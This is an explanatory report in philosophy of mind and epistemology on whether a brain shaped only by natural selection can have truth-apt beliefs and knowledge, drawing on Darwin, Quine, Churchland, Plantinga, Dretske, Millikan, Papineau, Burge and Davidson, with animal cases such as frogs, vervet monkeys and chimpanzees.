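# Can a brain shaped only by fitness have knowledge?

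## What is being asked when we ask whether an evolved brain knows anything?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. Biologists explain the brain largely in this way, as they explain the heart and the eye. But people also judge brains, unlike hearts, by whether they produce true beliefs, and a true belief may or may not amount to knowledge. The definition of natural selection does not include truth. Philosophers of mind, who study what thoughts are, and epistemologists, who study knowledge, therefore ask whether a brain shaped only by this process can have true thoughts and whether those thoughts can amount to knowledge.

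A frog sits still until something small and dark moves across its field of view, then shoots out its tongue. Usually the thing is a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter tosses past it. Frogs do this because ancestors whose nervous systems produced such snaps ate more and left more offspring. People naturally describe the frog as right about the fly and wrong about the pellet, but it is not obvious that this history of snaps, meals and offspring also includes a thought that could be right or wrong. If it does, philosophers disagree about whether the thought concerns flies, food or just small dark moving things. A person who sees a fly and remarks on it seems to have a stronger claim to knowledge than the frog, yet the person's brain has the same kind of history.

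### Belief, truth and knowledge

To believe something is to take it to be so. Every belief has a content, which is the way it represents the world, for instance that there is a fly to the left. The belief is true if the world is that way and false if it is not. Philosophers call a state truth-apt if it can be true or false, so false beliefs are truth-apt too. A sneeze is not truth-apt because it can't be either.

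Knowledge takes more than true belief. A gambler who feels certain, for no reason, that the next card is an ace does not know it, even if an ace turns up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* traces to Plato the proposal that the missing ingredient is justification, which makes a belief epistemically right to hold. Good evidence is the usual example, though theories differ on what justifies a belief, and on most of them a justified belief can still be false. Adding justification to true belief is still not enough for knowledge. Someone who reads the correct time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier has a justified true belief but is right only by luck. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier used cases of this sort to argue that justified true belief is not the same as knowledge. Bealer (1987) points out in *The Boundary Between Philosophy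 and Cognitive Science* that the mere possibility of one such case is enough to refute the equation. Philosophers still disagree about what must be added to true belief to make it knowledge.

Reliability is the tendency of a belief-forming process to yield mostly true beliefs in a given range of circumstances. Human colour vision, for example, is reliable at noon but close to useless by starlight. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga uses the word in much this way in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, where he calls a faculty such as memory or perception reliable if the great bulk of what it delivers is true. Fitness is an organism's expected success in leaving descendants.

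### How selection acts on inner states

A gene affects how a nervous system grows. The nervous system's inner states help cause movements, and those movements affect survival and reproduction. The gene becomes more or less common only through this last step. Nervous tissue takes energy to build and run, and a second look takes time. If two variants produce the same movements and use the same energy and time, their bearers will on average leave equal numbers of offspring, however much their inner states differ. An inner state can therefore affect selection through the behaviour it produces or the energy and time it requires, but not through its truth as such.

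A simple model from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this more exact. An organism faces an environment with two possible states and has two possible responses, each of which is better in one of the states. It also has an imperfect detector and responds automatically to the detector's signal. When does it do better by following the detector than by always responding in the same way? For a frog that would otherwise sit still, the answer comes to this:

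hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate > (chance of no fly × cost of a wasted snap) ÷ (chance of a fly × gain from a catch)

The hit rate is how often the frog snaps when there is a fly, and the false-alarm rate is how often it snaps when there is none. Some invented numbers show what the condition allows. Let a fly be present in one moment out of ten, let a catch be worth 5 units of fitness, and let a wasted snap cost 1. The right-hand side is then 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. A detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30% scores 3 on the left, so frogs that follow it will do better than frogs that never snap. (They also do better than frogs that snap all the time, which lose more on wasted snaps than they gain in flies.)

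Over 1,000 moments this frog snaps at 90 of the 100 flies and 270 times at nothing, so three out of four snaps are mistakes. If we read the detector's signal as "fly" and its silence as "no fly", the detector is correct in 720 of the 1,000 moments. A permanently silent detector would be correct in 900, but the frog would starve. Selection would not necessarily favour a sharper eye. An eye that removed every false alarm would save 270 units over the same period, but if growing and running it used more than that, the frogs with the cruder eye would still leave more descendants. The encyclopedia's own calculation assumes that detection uses no resources, though the encyclopedia notes that a fuller analysis would include them.

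The fitness calculation uses only the rates at which the frog snaps and what follows when it does, so the result would be the same whether the signal meant "fly", "food" or nothing at all.

### From behaviour to knowledge in three steps

The fact that human beings have survived does not by itself show that they know a good deal about the world. To get from survival to knowledge, we would have to show that adaptive behaviour involves states that can be true or false, that these states are mostly true, and that the resulting beliefs are justified and amount to knowledge. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

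Adaptive behaviour does not by itself show that an organism has states that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "sea moss" that detects predatory sea slugs by a chemical in the water and responds by growing spines. Growing spines takes resources, so there is a best concentration at which to start, and a biologist can calculate it. An organism that started at exactly that concentration would be very well adapted. Yet the biologist can describe all this in terms of chemicals, thresholds and spines without supposing that the moss thinks there is a slug nearby. Perhaps the chemical signal does represent slugs in some thin sense, but someone who believes this needs a theory of what makes one thing represent another, not just evidence that the moss is well adapted.

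Plantinga gives a well-known example of a creature whose beliefs are truth-apt but false, and whose behaviour is still adaptive. Paul, a prehistoric hominid, runs when a tiger approaches. He might run because he wants to live and thinks the tiger is dangerous. But he might instead think the tiger is a big friendly cat, want to pet it, and believe that the best way to pet it is to run away. Actions come from beliefs and desires together, so a false belief can still lead to the right action if the rest of the mind is odd in a way that compensates.

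The example shows that adaptive behaviour and false belief are compatible, but not that they are likely to go together over a lifetime. Paul's belief about petting would also make him run from any animal he hoped to tame, and in general a false belief that affects many different actions has more chances to cause trouble. *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth* (Boudry and Vlerick 2014) defends the common-sense assumption that true beliefs are better guides to the world than false ones. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and colleagues, by contrast, have built models in which perception tuned to fitness outcompetes accurate perception. The disagreement is about how often what is useful is also true, which Paul's example cannot settle.

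Imagine a people whose inborn food aversions evolved on an island where the red berries were poisonous. They believe that red berries are poisonous, and they have many similar beliefs about what is safe to eat. Some of them then move to a distant island with entirely different plants where, by coincidence, the same colours go with the same dangers. The migrants' beliefs about food are mostly true, but it is hard to say that they know which berries are poisonous, because their beliefs match the new berries only by luck.

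The relatives who stayed at home are a more difficult case. Their beliefs are true, and not by accident, since ancestors who lacked the aversion tended to die of it. Still, nobody on the island has ever tested a berry or could give a reason for avoiding one. Philosophers who think reliability is enough for knowledge will be inclined to say that these people know, while those who think a believer must have some reason available will say that they do not.

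Separating the steps also helps in reading sceptical arguments. Anyone who claims that evolution has given humans many false beliefs has already accepted that evolved brains have truth-apt states, because only a truth-apt state can be false.

### Darwin, Quine and Churchland

The best-known early statement of the worry is in a letter by Charles Darwin, *To William Graham 3 July 1881*. Darwin wrote to thank Graham for his book *The Creed of Science* and disagreed with some of it, but he shared the "inward conviction" that the universe is not the result of chance. However, he said a "horrid doubt" always arose about whether the convictions of the human mind, which developed from the minds of lower animals, "are of any value or at all trustworthy". He asked whether anyone would trust a monkey's convictions, if a monkey has any.

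Plantinga, who argues that belief in unguided evolution undermines itself, quotes these lines without the sentence about chance and calls the thought that evolved faculties are unlikely to be reliable "Darwin's Doubt". The omitted sentence shows that Darwin had in mind a conviction about the universe as a whole. Wollen (2021), in *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, found the same restriction in Darwin's letters and autobiographical writings. In 1860 Darwin told the botanist Asa Gray that the question of God was too deep for the human intellect, and that a dog might as well speculate about Newton's mind. In the autobiography he began in 1876, he asked whether a mind with such lowly origins could be trusted when it draws "such grand conclusions" about a First Cause. Wollen concludes that Darwin doubted abstruse metaphysical and theological beliefs, and beliefs that rest on intuition rather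 than evidence, but not all his beliefs. According to Wollen, Plantinga has acknowledged that Darwin probably did not have everyday beliefs in mind.

Darwin's stated reason also differs from the modern one. He appeals in the letter to descent from animals with lesser minds, and in that passage he does not mention that selection acts on reproduction rather than on truth. Graham, in *From William Graham* (1881), found this unconvincing. He replied that human powers of reasoning developed in the same way, and that animals actually share them, yet surely nobody distrusts reasoning for that reason. He asked why the faculty that supplies reasoning with its data should be different. This seems a fair answer to the argument from ancestry, but it does not address the argument from selection, which applies to reasoning and intuition alike.

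Nearly a century later, the American philosopher W. V. Quine took a more optimistic view in "Natural Kinds" (1969), an essay about induction, the practice of expecting new cases to resemble old ones. Induction requires some inborn sense of which things are alike. Quine used natural selection to explain why that sense should match the way nature is arranged. According to Quotewise, he wrote that creatures that persistently get their inductions wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind".

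The line applies only to creatures that are repeatedly wrong about things that can kill them or stop them breeding. It doesn't cover false beliefs without such effects, though people often cite it as support for human beliefs in general. In a passage that Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, Quine says the sense of similarity is "presumably" a product of selection, and only insofar as it brings reasonable success in "our primitive inductions". He adds that as science develops, it moves away from this animal sense of similarity towards one determined by its own hypotheses.

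Work of this kind is called evolutionary epistemology, a name the psychologist Donald Campbell introduced in 1974. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* notes that Campbell refused to be called the field's founder because he thought the idea had been springing up for a hundred years. One programme in the field studies how brains, senses and other cognitive mechanisms evolved, and another treats the growth of scientific theories and culture as a kind of evolution. One could fail without the other failing, and only the programme on mechanisms bears directly on whether an evolved brain can know things. Many in the field also use "knowledge" very broadly, for any relation by which an organism copes with its surroundings, with or without language. The sea moss knows about slugs in that sense, but this leaves open whether an evolved brain has knowledge in the ordinary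 sense. A standard complaint, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects with the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, is that a causal history of our faculties describes how people come to believe things but not whether they are justified in believing them.

The remark most often quoted in reply to Quine is "Truth, whatever that is, definitely takes the hindmost," from the philosopher Patricia Churchland's 1987 paper "Epistemology in the Age of Neuroscience". In the passage leading up to it, as Plantinga quotes it, she wrote that a nervous system enables an organism to succeed at feeding, fleeing, fighting and reproducing, and that its main task is to get the body parts where they should be. She adds that a fancier way of representing the world is an advantage so long as it suits the organism's way of life and improves its chances of survival.

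Plantinga suggests that Churchland's remark perhaps means that evolved faculties are probably unreliable if no God guided their evolution. In context, she seems to mean something more modest. According to Middlebury's *Patricia Churchland — Epistemology in the Age of Neuroscience*, a college course page on the paper, she was arguing that one cannot study cognition apart from an animal's niche and needs, as though it existed for its own sake. She also continued to write about knowledge. In *How Do Neurons Know* (2004), she observes that a human, a dog and a frog will represent the same pond quite differently. The human may care whether the water is fit to drink, the dog wants a swim, and the frog is after flies and somewhere to lay its eggs. All three representations could be selective and still accurate. Even if selection acts on survival first, it takes a separate argument to show that the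 representations it produces are mostly false.

Her aside about truth, "whatever that is", bears on the earlier question of what makes an inner state capable of being true or false. Quine and Plantinga both write as if the creatures they discuss clearly have true or false beliefs, but for a frog, and certainly for a sea moss, someone would first have to answer that question.

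## What makes a thought capable of being true or false?

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools, until it closes a switch and turns on the furnace. Trees in dry regions often grow a wide ring of wood in a wet year and a narrow one in a drought. The bend of the strip and the width of the ring depend on conditions around them, much as the states of a frog's brain depend on the flies in front of it. But nobody thinks a tree ring is a belief about rainfall. If the frog's brain state can be true or false and the ring cannot, something besides this dependence must explain the difference.

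Philosophers have proposed several conditions for a state to be truth-apt, and the most demanding would exclude every animal except human beings.

### Why information is never false

The American philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of knowledge and belief on dependence of this kind. According to Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that a thing s has a feature F when

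P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if, given the reading, it is certain that there is some. (This takes for granted that the gauge's spring works and so on. If every imaginable fault counted as a live possibility, nothing would carry any information.)

Dretske had reasons for requiring certainty. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and he saw no point in saying they have the information that it is. With a lower threshold, information could also be lost along a chain of signals. Suppose the threshold is 90% and each of two links makes its source 91% probable. Each link would carry the information about its own source, but the original source may be less than 90% probable given the final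 signal, which would then not carry the information about it.

On this definition, information cannot be false. Suppose caterpillars strip a tree in a wet year, so its ring is narrow. A scientist who infers a drought is mistaken, but the ring contains no false information. Because caterpillars are a real possibility in that forest, narrow rings there never carried the information that the year was dry, only that the tree grew slowly. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, the strip bends as it would in a warm room, but it carries information only about its own temperature. Because someone put the thermostat on the wall to track the room's temperature, people say it got the temperature wrong.

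Researchers use "representation" at three levels, according to *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. At the first level, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The second level also requires that the information bear on the system's goals or be in a format that other parts of the system could use. The third requires that the state actually affect behaviour or other parts of the system. The review does not treat any one level as the correct usage, because they suit different kinds of research.

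They point out, however, that the first level has no place for misrepresentation. A person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will reach to the left for a cup on the right. Their visual states depend on the scene as closely as anyone else's, so we can't call those states wrong based on the amount of information they carry. Similarly, a brain area that responds to faces, and occasionally to electrical outlets that look like faces, represents "face or outlet" at the first level and never errs. So when a neuroscientist reports that certain cells represent edges, this may not imply that the cells' activity can be true or false.

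### A standard that a state can miss

Dretske's solution was to look at what a type of signal is for. Mapmakers use blue patches to mark water, so a blue patch means water even if a careless mapmaker puts one in a desert. Dretske thought that learning can give nerve cells a function in a similar way, even though nobody assigns it. A child who learns what birds are, from examples and corrections, develops an inner state that responds to birds. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has set off a state whose function is to carry information about birds, so the child has a false belief.

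At a minimum, a state that can be true or false must be supposed to match the world in some way, and it must be possible for it to fail. No one assigned the frog's brain state its role or taught the frog, so many philosophers look for the standard in the state's proper function, which is the effect for which selection favoured it. If that works, the frog meets the condition, and perhaps so does the sea moss that grows spines when it detects slugs. The thermostat also meets it, but only because of what its owner wants from it.

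This seems to let in too much. Hearts are supposed to pump and sometimes fail, yet a failing heart is not false. The usual answer is that a representation must be judged by whether it matches some further condition. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, describes representations as states whose biological function is to guide behaviour in ways that suit a certain condition, which is what they represent. This excludes hearts but probably not the sea moss, whose chemical signal guides the growth of spines in a way that suits the presence of slugs. Other critics doubt that correlation and function are the right ingredients for representation. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that Dretske's later attempt to combine them fails, though he thought the failure pointed towards a better theory.

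### Describing, commanding and doing both

Commands also have a standard that events can fail to meet. A soldier who leaves a gate open after being ordered to shut it has failed to carry out the order, but the order was not false. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. People can use a grocery list to shop or to record what is already in the bag. When the list and the bag do not match, a shopper should change what is in the bag, but someone taking stock should correct the list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs are like the stock list, so they are mistaken when they do not match the world. Desires are like the shopping list, and a mismatch only leaves them unsatisfied.

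Millikan thinks that simple animal signals describe the world and direct action at the same time. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. When a hen gives her food call, her chicks come and eat. The call directs them to come, and it helps them only if there is food where she is, so it also describes the place as having food. The chicks presumably respond to the call directly, without forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat and working out what to do.

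Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Robert Seyfarth and colleagues reported in 1980 that the monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Papineau argues that a call's content depends on how the listeners respond, not on what triggers the call. Looking up is the right response to an eagle, so the call that makes monkeys look up means that there is an eagle, even if clouds and low-flying aeroplanes often trigger it.

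On Millikan's reading, the eagle call has two contents, a description and a directive, and the description can be true or false whether or not listeners follow the directive. If there is an eagle and the listeners look up, the description is true and they follow the directive. If the caller saw only a cloud and the listeners still look up, they follow the directive although the description is false. If a monkey goes on feeding under a real eagle, the description is true but the monkey ignores the directive. If there is only a cloud and nobody looks up, the description is false and nobody follows the directive, which happens to do no harm.

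Most of the vervets' eagle alarms could be false, and the call would still mean the same thing. Callers might do best by raising the alarm at almost anything, like the imaginary frog with its crude detector. Papineau offers this as a supposition, not a finding about vervets. He argues that false alarms never did the monkeys any good, so the benefits that explain why the call exists all came from occasions when there was an eagle. By the same reasoning, three out of four of the frog's "fly" signals were false.

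A sceptic can say that an eagle call given when there is no eagle is not false but out of place, like a needless shout of "Take cover!" That order is useful only when there is some danger, and people would stop obeying it if there never were, yet someone who shouts it when there is no danger has given a pointless order, not a false one. Millikan would reply that the eagle call works as selection shaped it to work only if there is an eagle, and that this is what having a truth condition amounts to. But "Take cover!" depends on danger in much the same way. For signals tied to a single response, there may be no real difference between being false and being out of place.

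The choice has more substance once a creature can put the same state to several uses. Millikan's example is her belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. It can help her keep dry or work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella, and in both cases it works properly only if the umbrella is there. Such a state does not direct any particular action, so the animal must be able to combine it with a goal, which takes at least simple inference. Rats seem able to do this. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without any reward. When food appeared at the end of the maze, the rats quickly did as well as others that had found food there all along. They had apparently stored facts about the maze before they had any use for them.

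Some philosophers doubt that Millikan can keep the double signals separate from ordinary beliefs. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that her wider theory makes every representation a pushmi-pullyu, which would remove the contrast the idea was meant to draw. Even if Artiga is right, someone could give up that theory and keep the distinction, which still helps explain how chicks find food without reasoning about it. Ward (2026) would attribute directive states more sparingly, requiring that such a state help bring about an outcome in varying conditions without being tied to any particular behaviour. A call that always produces the same upward glance would probably fail that test.

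### Accurate percepts and true thoughts

So far this report has used "true" for both what animals see and what people think. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge distinguishes the two. A percept, such as the way a fly looks to an animal at a given moment, can be accurate or inaccurate, and it can be more accurate about the fly's direction than about its distance. A thought such as "there is a fly on the left" has the structure of a proposition, so someone can assert it, deny it or reason from it. People can think that there is no fly, or that if there is a fly the frog will jump, but they cannot see a conditional. Burge therefore reserves truth and falsity for propositional thoughts.

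He also thinks that many organisms have neither percepts nor thoughts. When a person walks away, their image on the retina shrinks, but they do not seem to get shorter. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy, and Burge thinks a nervous system that has it represents things outside the body rather than only registering stimulation. Bacteria and amoebas lack it, and the sea moss would presumably lack it too. Bees and jumping spiders have it, and frogs probably do as well, since in the 1970s Jörg-Peter Ewert found that toads choose prey by its actual size and not by the size of its image in the eye.

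Papineau accepts that perceptions and maps have truth conditions, though dense and complicated ones that are hard to put into words. Burge can answer that a sentence may describe when a percept is accurate without the percept having the structure of a sentence, just as a caption does not give a photograph a grammar. The distinction between truth and accuracy matters for some questions but not others. When a commenter raised it in a discussion of Donald Hoffman's work on Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception*, the philosopher Jonathan Cohen replied that it did not affect that dispute. Hoffman denies that our percepts match the world, which is just as controversial whether one calls the match truth or accuracy. The distinction does matter to whether a frog has beliefs, because on Burge's view an animal could see flies accurately all its life without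 ever having a true thought.

### Thoughts with parts

*The Varieties of Reference* (Gareth Evans, 1982) proposes a test for whether a state has the structure of a proposition, which philosophers call the generality constraint. If someone can think that a is F, and has an idea of what it is to be G, they must be able to think that a is G. If they can also think about b, they must be able to think that b is F. So anyone who can think that the fly is above the stone can think that the stone is above the fly, however unlikely that is.

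Vervet calls fail the test of having parts that can be recombined, because no part of the eagle call stands for eagles and could be reused in a call for "the eagle has gone". A honeybee's dance does a little better. Its angle indicates the direction of the food and its length the distance, and any direction can go with any distance, but the dance can't convey anything else. Baboons may pass the test in the limited area of social relations. When Dorothy Cheney, Robert Seyfarth and Joan Silk played recordings of a low-ranking female's grunts followed by a higher-ranking female's fearful barks, baboons paid more attention than when the sequence fitted the usual ranks. This suggests that they keep track of who is doing what to whom for many pairs of individuals.

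It is less clear that truth itself requires parts of this kind. In 1775 colonists in Boston agreed to signal from a church tower with one lantern if British troops were leaving by land and two if by sea. A single lantern would have been false if the troops had taken boats, although the signal has no parts that can combine into new messages. The lantern may have borrowed its meaning from people whose thoughts did have parts, but a monkey's call does not need to borrow meaning from anyone if natural selection can set a standard for it. Evans intended the constraint for thoughts made up of concepts, and allowed that perception could have a different sort of content. It seems best to treat the constraint as a condition on conceptual thought, not on every state that can misrepresent.

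### The parrot and the chimpanzee

Someone could train a parrot to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and it may be as reliable as a person. The philosopher Robert Brandom, who uses this example in *Making It Explicit* (1994), denies that the parrot has said or thought that anything is red. A person who calls a thing red takes this to follow from its being scarlet, to imply that it has a colour, and to rule out its being green all over. The parrot makes none of these inferences. Brandom compares it to iron, which reliably responds to damp surroundings by rusting but has no concept of damp.

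Brandom was developing an idea from Wilfrid Sellars's essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956). Sellars argued that to call something knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. For Brandom, a state gets its content from what would count as a reason for it and what it would be a reason for. Adults who speak a language clearly have states with such content, whereas thermostats, parrots and frogs do not. Small children are a harder case because they use the word "red" before they master most of these connections. A follower of Brandom can say that understanding comes in degrees and that adults help children gain it by treating them as if they already had reasons.

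Recent experiments make it harder to say that only speakers respond to reasons. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, describes studies in which chimpanzees looked for food in one of two places. In one study, 15 chimpanzees chose a place after receiving evidence for it, then received evidence for the other. They switched more often when the first evidence was weak and the second strong than when the first was strong and the second weak. In another study, 22 chimpanzees chose a place because they had seen what looked like food there through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a clear screen or a screen with a picture of an apple on it. The chimpanzees were more likely to switch after seeing the picture, which explained what they had seen, than after seeing the clear screen. A version with sound, in which the rattling turned out to come from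 a stone, gave a similar result.

The picture only removed the reason for the first choice, as a defeater does when a person learns that their evidence was misleading. It did not indicate that there was food in the other place. The chimpanzees may simply have kept a running estimate of how likely each place was to hold food, and lowered one estimate when they saw the picture. Even so, an animal that lowers its estimate for this reason is already treating one thing as bearing on another. Chimpanzees cannot ask each other for reasons, so they do not meet Brandom's full condition, but they do seem to meet a weaker one, that a belief must be open to revision by evidence.

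### Davidson's dog

The philosopher Norman Malcolm argued that dogs have beliefs, using the example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog does not see this and barks up at the oak. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, asks which belief that is. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree, but it is hard to say what would make one description right for the dog and the other wrong. Thinking of something as a tree also seems to require many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water.

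Davidson admitted that this does not prove that thought requires language. His main argument is that a creature must have the concept of belief to have beliefs, and must be able to communicate in language to have that concept. Having the concept involves grasping the difference between true and false beliefs. On this view, dogs, chimpanzees and babies have no beliefs.

Male wasps that try to mate with hammer orchids illustrate the first step. Murphy's course handout *Donald Davidson* contrasts such a wasp with a man who mistakes a plant for a woman. The man can discover his mistake, but the wasp, according to the handout, has no belief and "just does what it does". Davidson knew that we can successfully explain what dogs and even frogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. He replied that someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain one's behaviour just as successfully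 by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane.

Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, replies that the argument fails however one understands "the concept of belief". The phrase might mean the ability to see that another person has a false belief, which standard tests find in children only at about four. But a child of two or three who says "I think the ball is under the bed" surely has a belief about the ball. Some researchers, using tests without words, report that infants show this ability before they can talk. If they are right, the concept does not depend on language, and the second step fails instead.

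Davidson may have meant something weaker, a sense that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. He thought surprise reveals this sense, because being surprised means finding that something one believed was false. However, infants appear to be surprised long before they speak. Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds two toys going behind a screen, one after the other, and the infants looked longer when the screen came down to reveal only one. A defender of Davidson could reply that a longer look shows only that something broke a pattern, not that the infant thought "I was wrong". This is possible, but surprise would then no longer be a simple behavioural sign of the sense Davidson described.

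The first step looks doubtful. Noticing that one has made a mistake requires some idea of a mistake, but making one does not seem to. The chimpanzee results also cast doubt on the second step. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, conclude that the animals evaluate conflicting pieces of evidence "within a reflective process". If that is right, chimpanzees can assess their own grounds for a choice without a language in which to discuss them.

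### Does belief aim at truth?

A child who pretends that a chair is an elephant has a false thought but has not made a mistake. Being capable of truth or falsity therefore does not alone distinguish belief from pretending or guessing. In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams said that beliefs aim at truth, and he used this to explain why nobody can just decide to believe something. A person who knew they had adopted a view for a reward, regardless of whether it was true, could hardly regard it as a belief about how things are.

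David Velleman developed the idea in "On the Aim of Belief" (2000). Imagining something, assuming it for the sake of argument and believing it are all ways of treating it as true. In Velleman's view, only the believer does so with the aim of getting it right, which is why a false belief is defective and a false fantasy is not. A believer can have this aim without being aware of it, if some system in the mind forms, revises and drops beliefs in ways that tend to keep them true. Chimpanzees that change their choice when the evidence changes could meet this condition, but the hammer orchid's wasp probably does not if it keeps returning to the flower.

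People hold some beliefs because they are comforting, and evolution might have produced others for reasons unrelated to truth. Baker and colleagues' example is a representation of nearby predators that, like the eagle call, errs towards false alarms. On Velleman's view, such a representation can still be a belief if the creature has some way of correcting it, since an aim can exist even if it isn't often achieved.

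## Can natural selection give a brain state a meaning?

Nobody gave the frog's brain state a role in the way that mapmakers gave one to blue patches. But many parts of a frog are for something, as its heart is for pumping blood, and biologists can explain this by natural selection without supposing that anyone intended it. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that extends this explanation to brain states. They hold that what a state represents depends on what natural selection, or some similar process, favoured it for doing.

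### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Doctors find the sound useful, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, who inherited the genes for such hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's proper function, and the sound is a side effect.

According to Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), a thing has a proper function, roughly, if it is a copy of earlier things that did the same job and exists partly because they did it. A new thing can also get a function from the device that made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of an octopus whose skin changes to match its surroundings. The mechanisms in the skin have the function of hiding octopuses, so a pattern they produce on a particular reef has the function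 of hiding the octopus there, even if no octopus has ever had that pattern before. This matters for thoughts because people constantly think things that none of their ancestors thought.

Because functions come from history, a thing can have a function that it cannot perform. Millikan mentions a diseased heart that cannot pump and a can opener too defective to open cans. Functions can also lapse. The wings of the penguin's ancestors were for flying, but its flippers are not, so some philosophers count only recent selection. To say that a diseased heart is supposed to pump means only that there are hearts now because earlier hearts pumped. It does not imply that anyone ought to do anything.

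### How a signal can be false

If a brain state represented whatever causes it, it could never be wrong, because each apparent error would add to what it represents. A brain area that responds to faces and also to electrical outlets would represent "face or outlet", so responding to an outlet would not be a mistake. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem because the content becomes a list joined by "or".

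Teleosemantics does not give every cause the same weight. If we apply Papineau's version to the frog, it goes like this:

1. A nerve signal from the frog's eye makes its tongue shoot out.
2. In the frog's ancestors, some of these snaps brought in food. Frogs that ate more left more offspring, which inherited the same wiring. Bringing in food is therefore the function of the system that responds to the signal.
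3. Those snaps brought in food because there was food where the tongue landed.
4. The signal therefore represents that there is food at that place. It is true if there is and false if there is not.

When the frog snaps at a pellet, no food is in front of it, so the signal is false. Millikan would say that the tongue system then cannot perform its function in the normal way. The "normal" way is the one that explains why frogs have such a system, whether or not that way is usual.

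The first three steps involve only wiring, snaps, food and offspring. Only the last step uses the word "true", to mean that whatever made the earlier snaps beneficial is present. So the theory does not explain truth by assuming that selection favoured true signals, which would be circular.

A frog's signal can be false even when every part of the frog is healthy, because the wrong kind of object may have flown past. Acting on a false belief can also turn out well. In one of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and comes across a pool on the way. The monkey gets its drink, but Papineau denies that the belief performed its function, which was to fit the monkey's movements to water in the stream. He compares this to an insect whose camouflage delights a child, whose laughter scares off a bird. The camouflage saves the insect without performing its function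 of hiding it.

### Does content come from use or from causes?

Millikan and Papineau explain a signal's content by looking at the systems that use it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving has helped beavers only when there was danger. So on Millikan's theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a splash means that there is danger at that place and time. The same rule covers every splash, so a beaver can warn of danger at a spot where no beaver has ever splashed.

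The theory needs some limit on which conditions for success count as part of a signal's meaning. A frog's snap needs gravity and oxygen to succeed, but the signal hardly means that gravity is normal. One answer is to count only conditions that do not normally hold when the signal is absent. Critics add that catching a fly won't help the frog if the fly is infected or a crow is nearby, so perhaps the signal means "uninfected food and no crow". Millikan replies that the frog's eye picks up no information about infection or crows, so its function cannot be to signal their absence. The reply seems fair, but it relies on what the eye can respond to, so her theory is less purely about how signals are used than it first appears.

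Papineau ties content to the most immediate job of each part. The heart has done its job once it has pumped the blood, even if faulty lungs have put no oxygen in the blood. Likewise, a desire for water has done its job once water is in the body, even if a stomach disorder keeps the water from helping. A belief that guides a thirsty person is therefore about where there is water, not about what will help them survive. Desires with no history, such as a wish to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, are harder to explain this way. Papineau could say that people assemble such desires from concepts that got their content in other thoughts, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone would still have to spell this out.

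Dretske started instead with what a state has the function of indicating. He found a difficulty in the case of certain sea bacteria that die in oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their waters is also down, into mud without oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen. If the function of their internal magnets is to indicate where there is no oxygen, the magnets have misled the bacteria. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have done so correctly. The history of selection seems to fit both descriptions.

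Dretske's solution was to require learning. If an animal can learn to recognise food by its look, smell, sound and any number of other cues, then its "food" state cannot indicate any fixed list of cues. A serious drawback is that inborn perception would then have no definite content, and Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

The philosopher Karen Neander kept the focus on causes but did not require learning. On her theory, if selection favoured a perceptual system because it produced a certain state in response to something, the state represents that thing. A system responds only to what can affect it. A fly's size, darkness and movement affect the frog's eye but its nutritional value does not, so the signal represents something small, dark and moving. Light entering the eye also causes the signal, but Neander points out that the frog responds to the light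 as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

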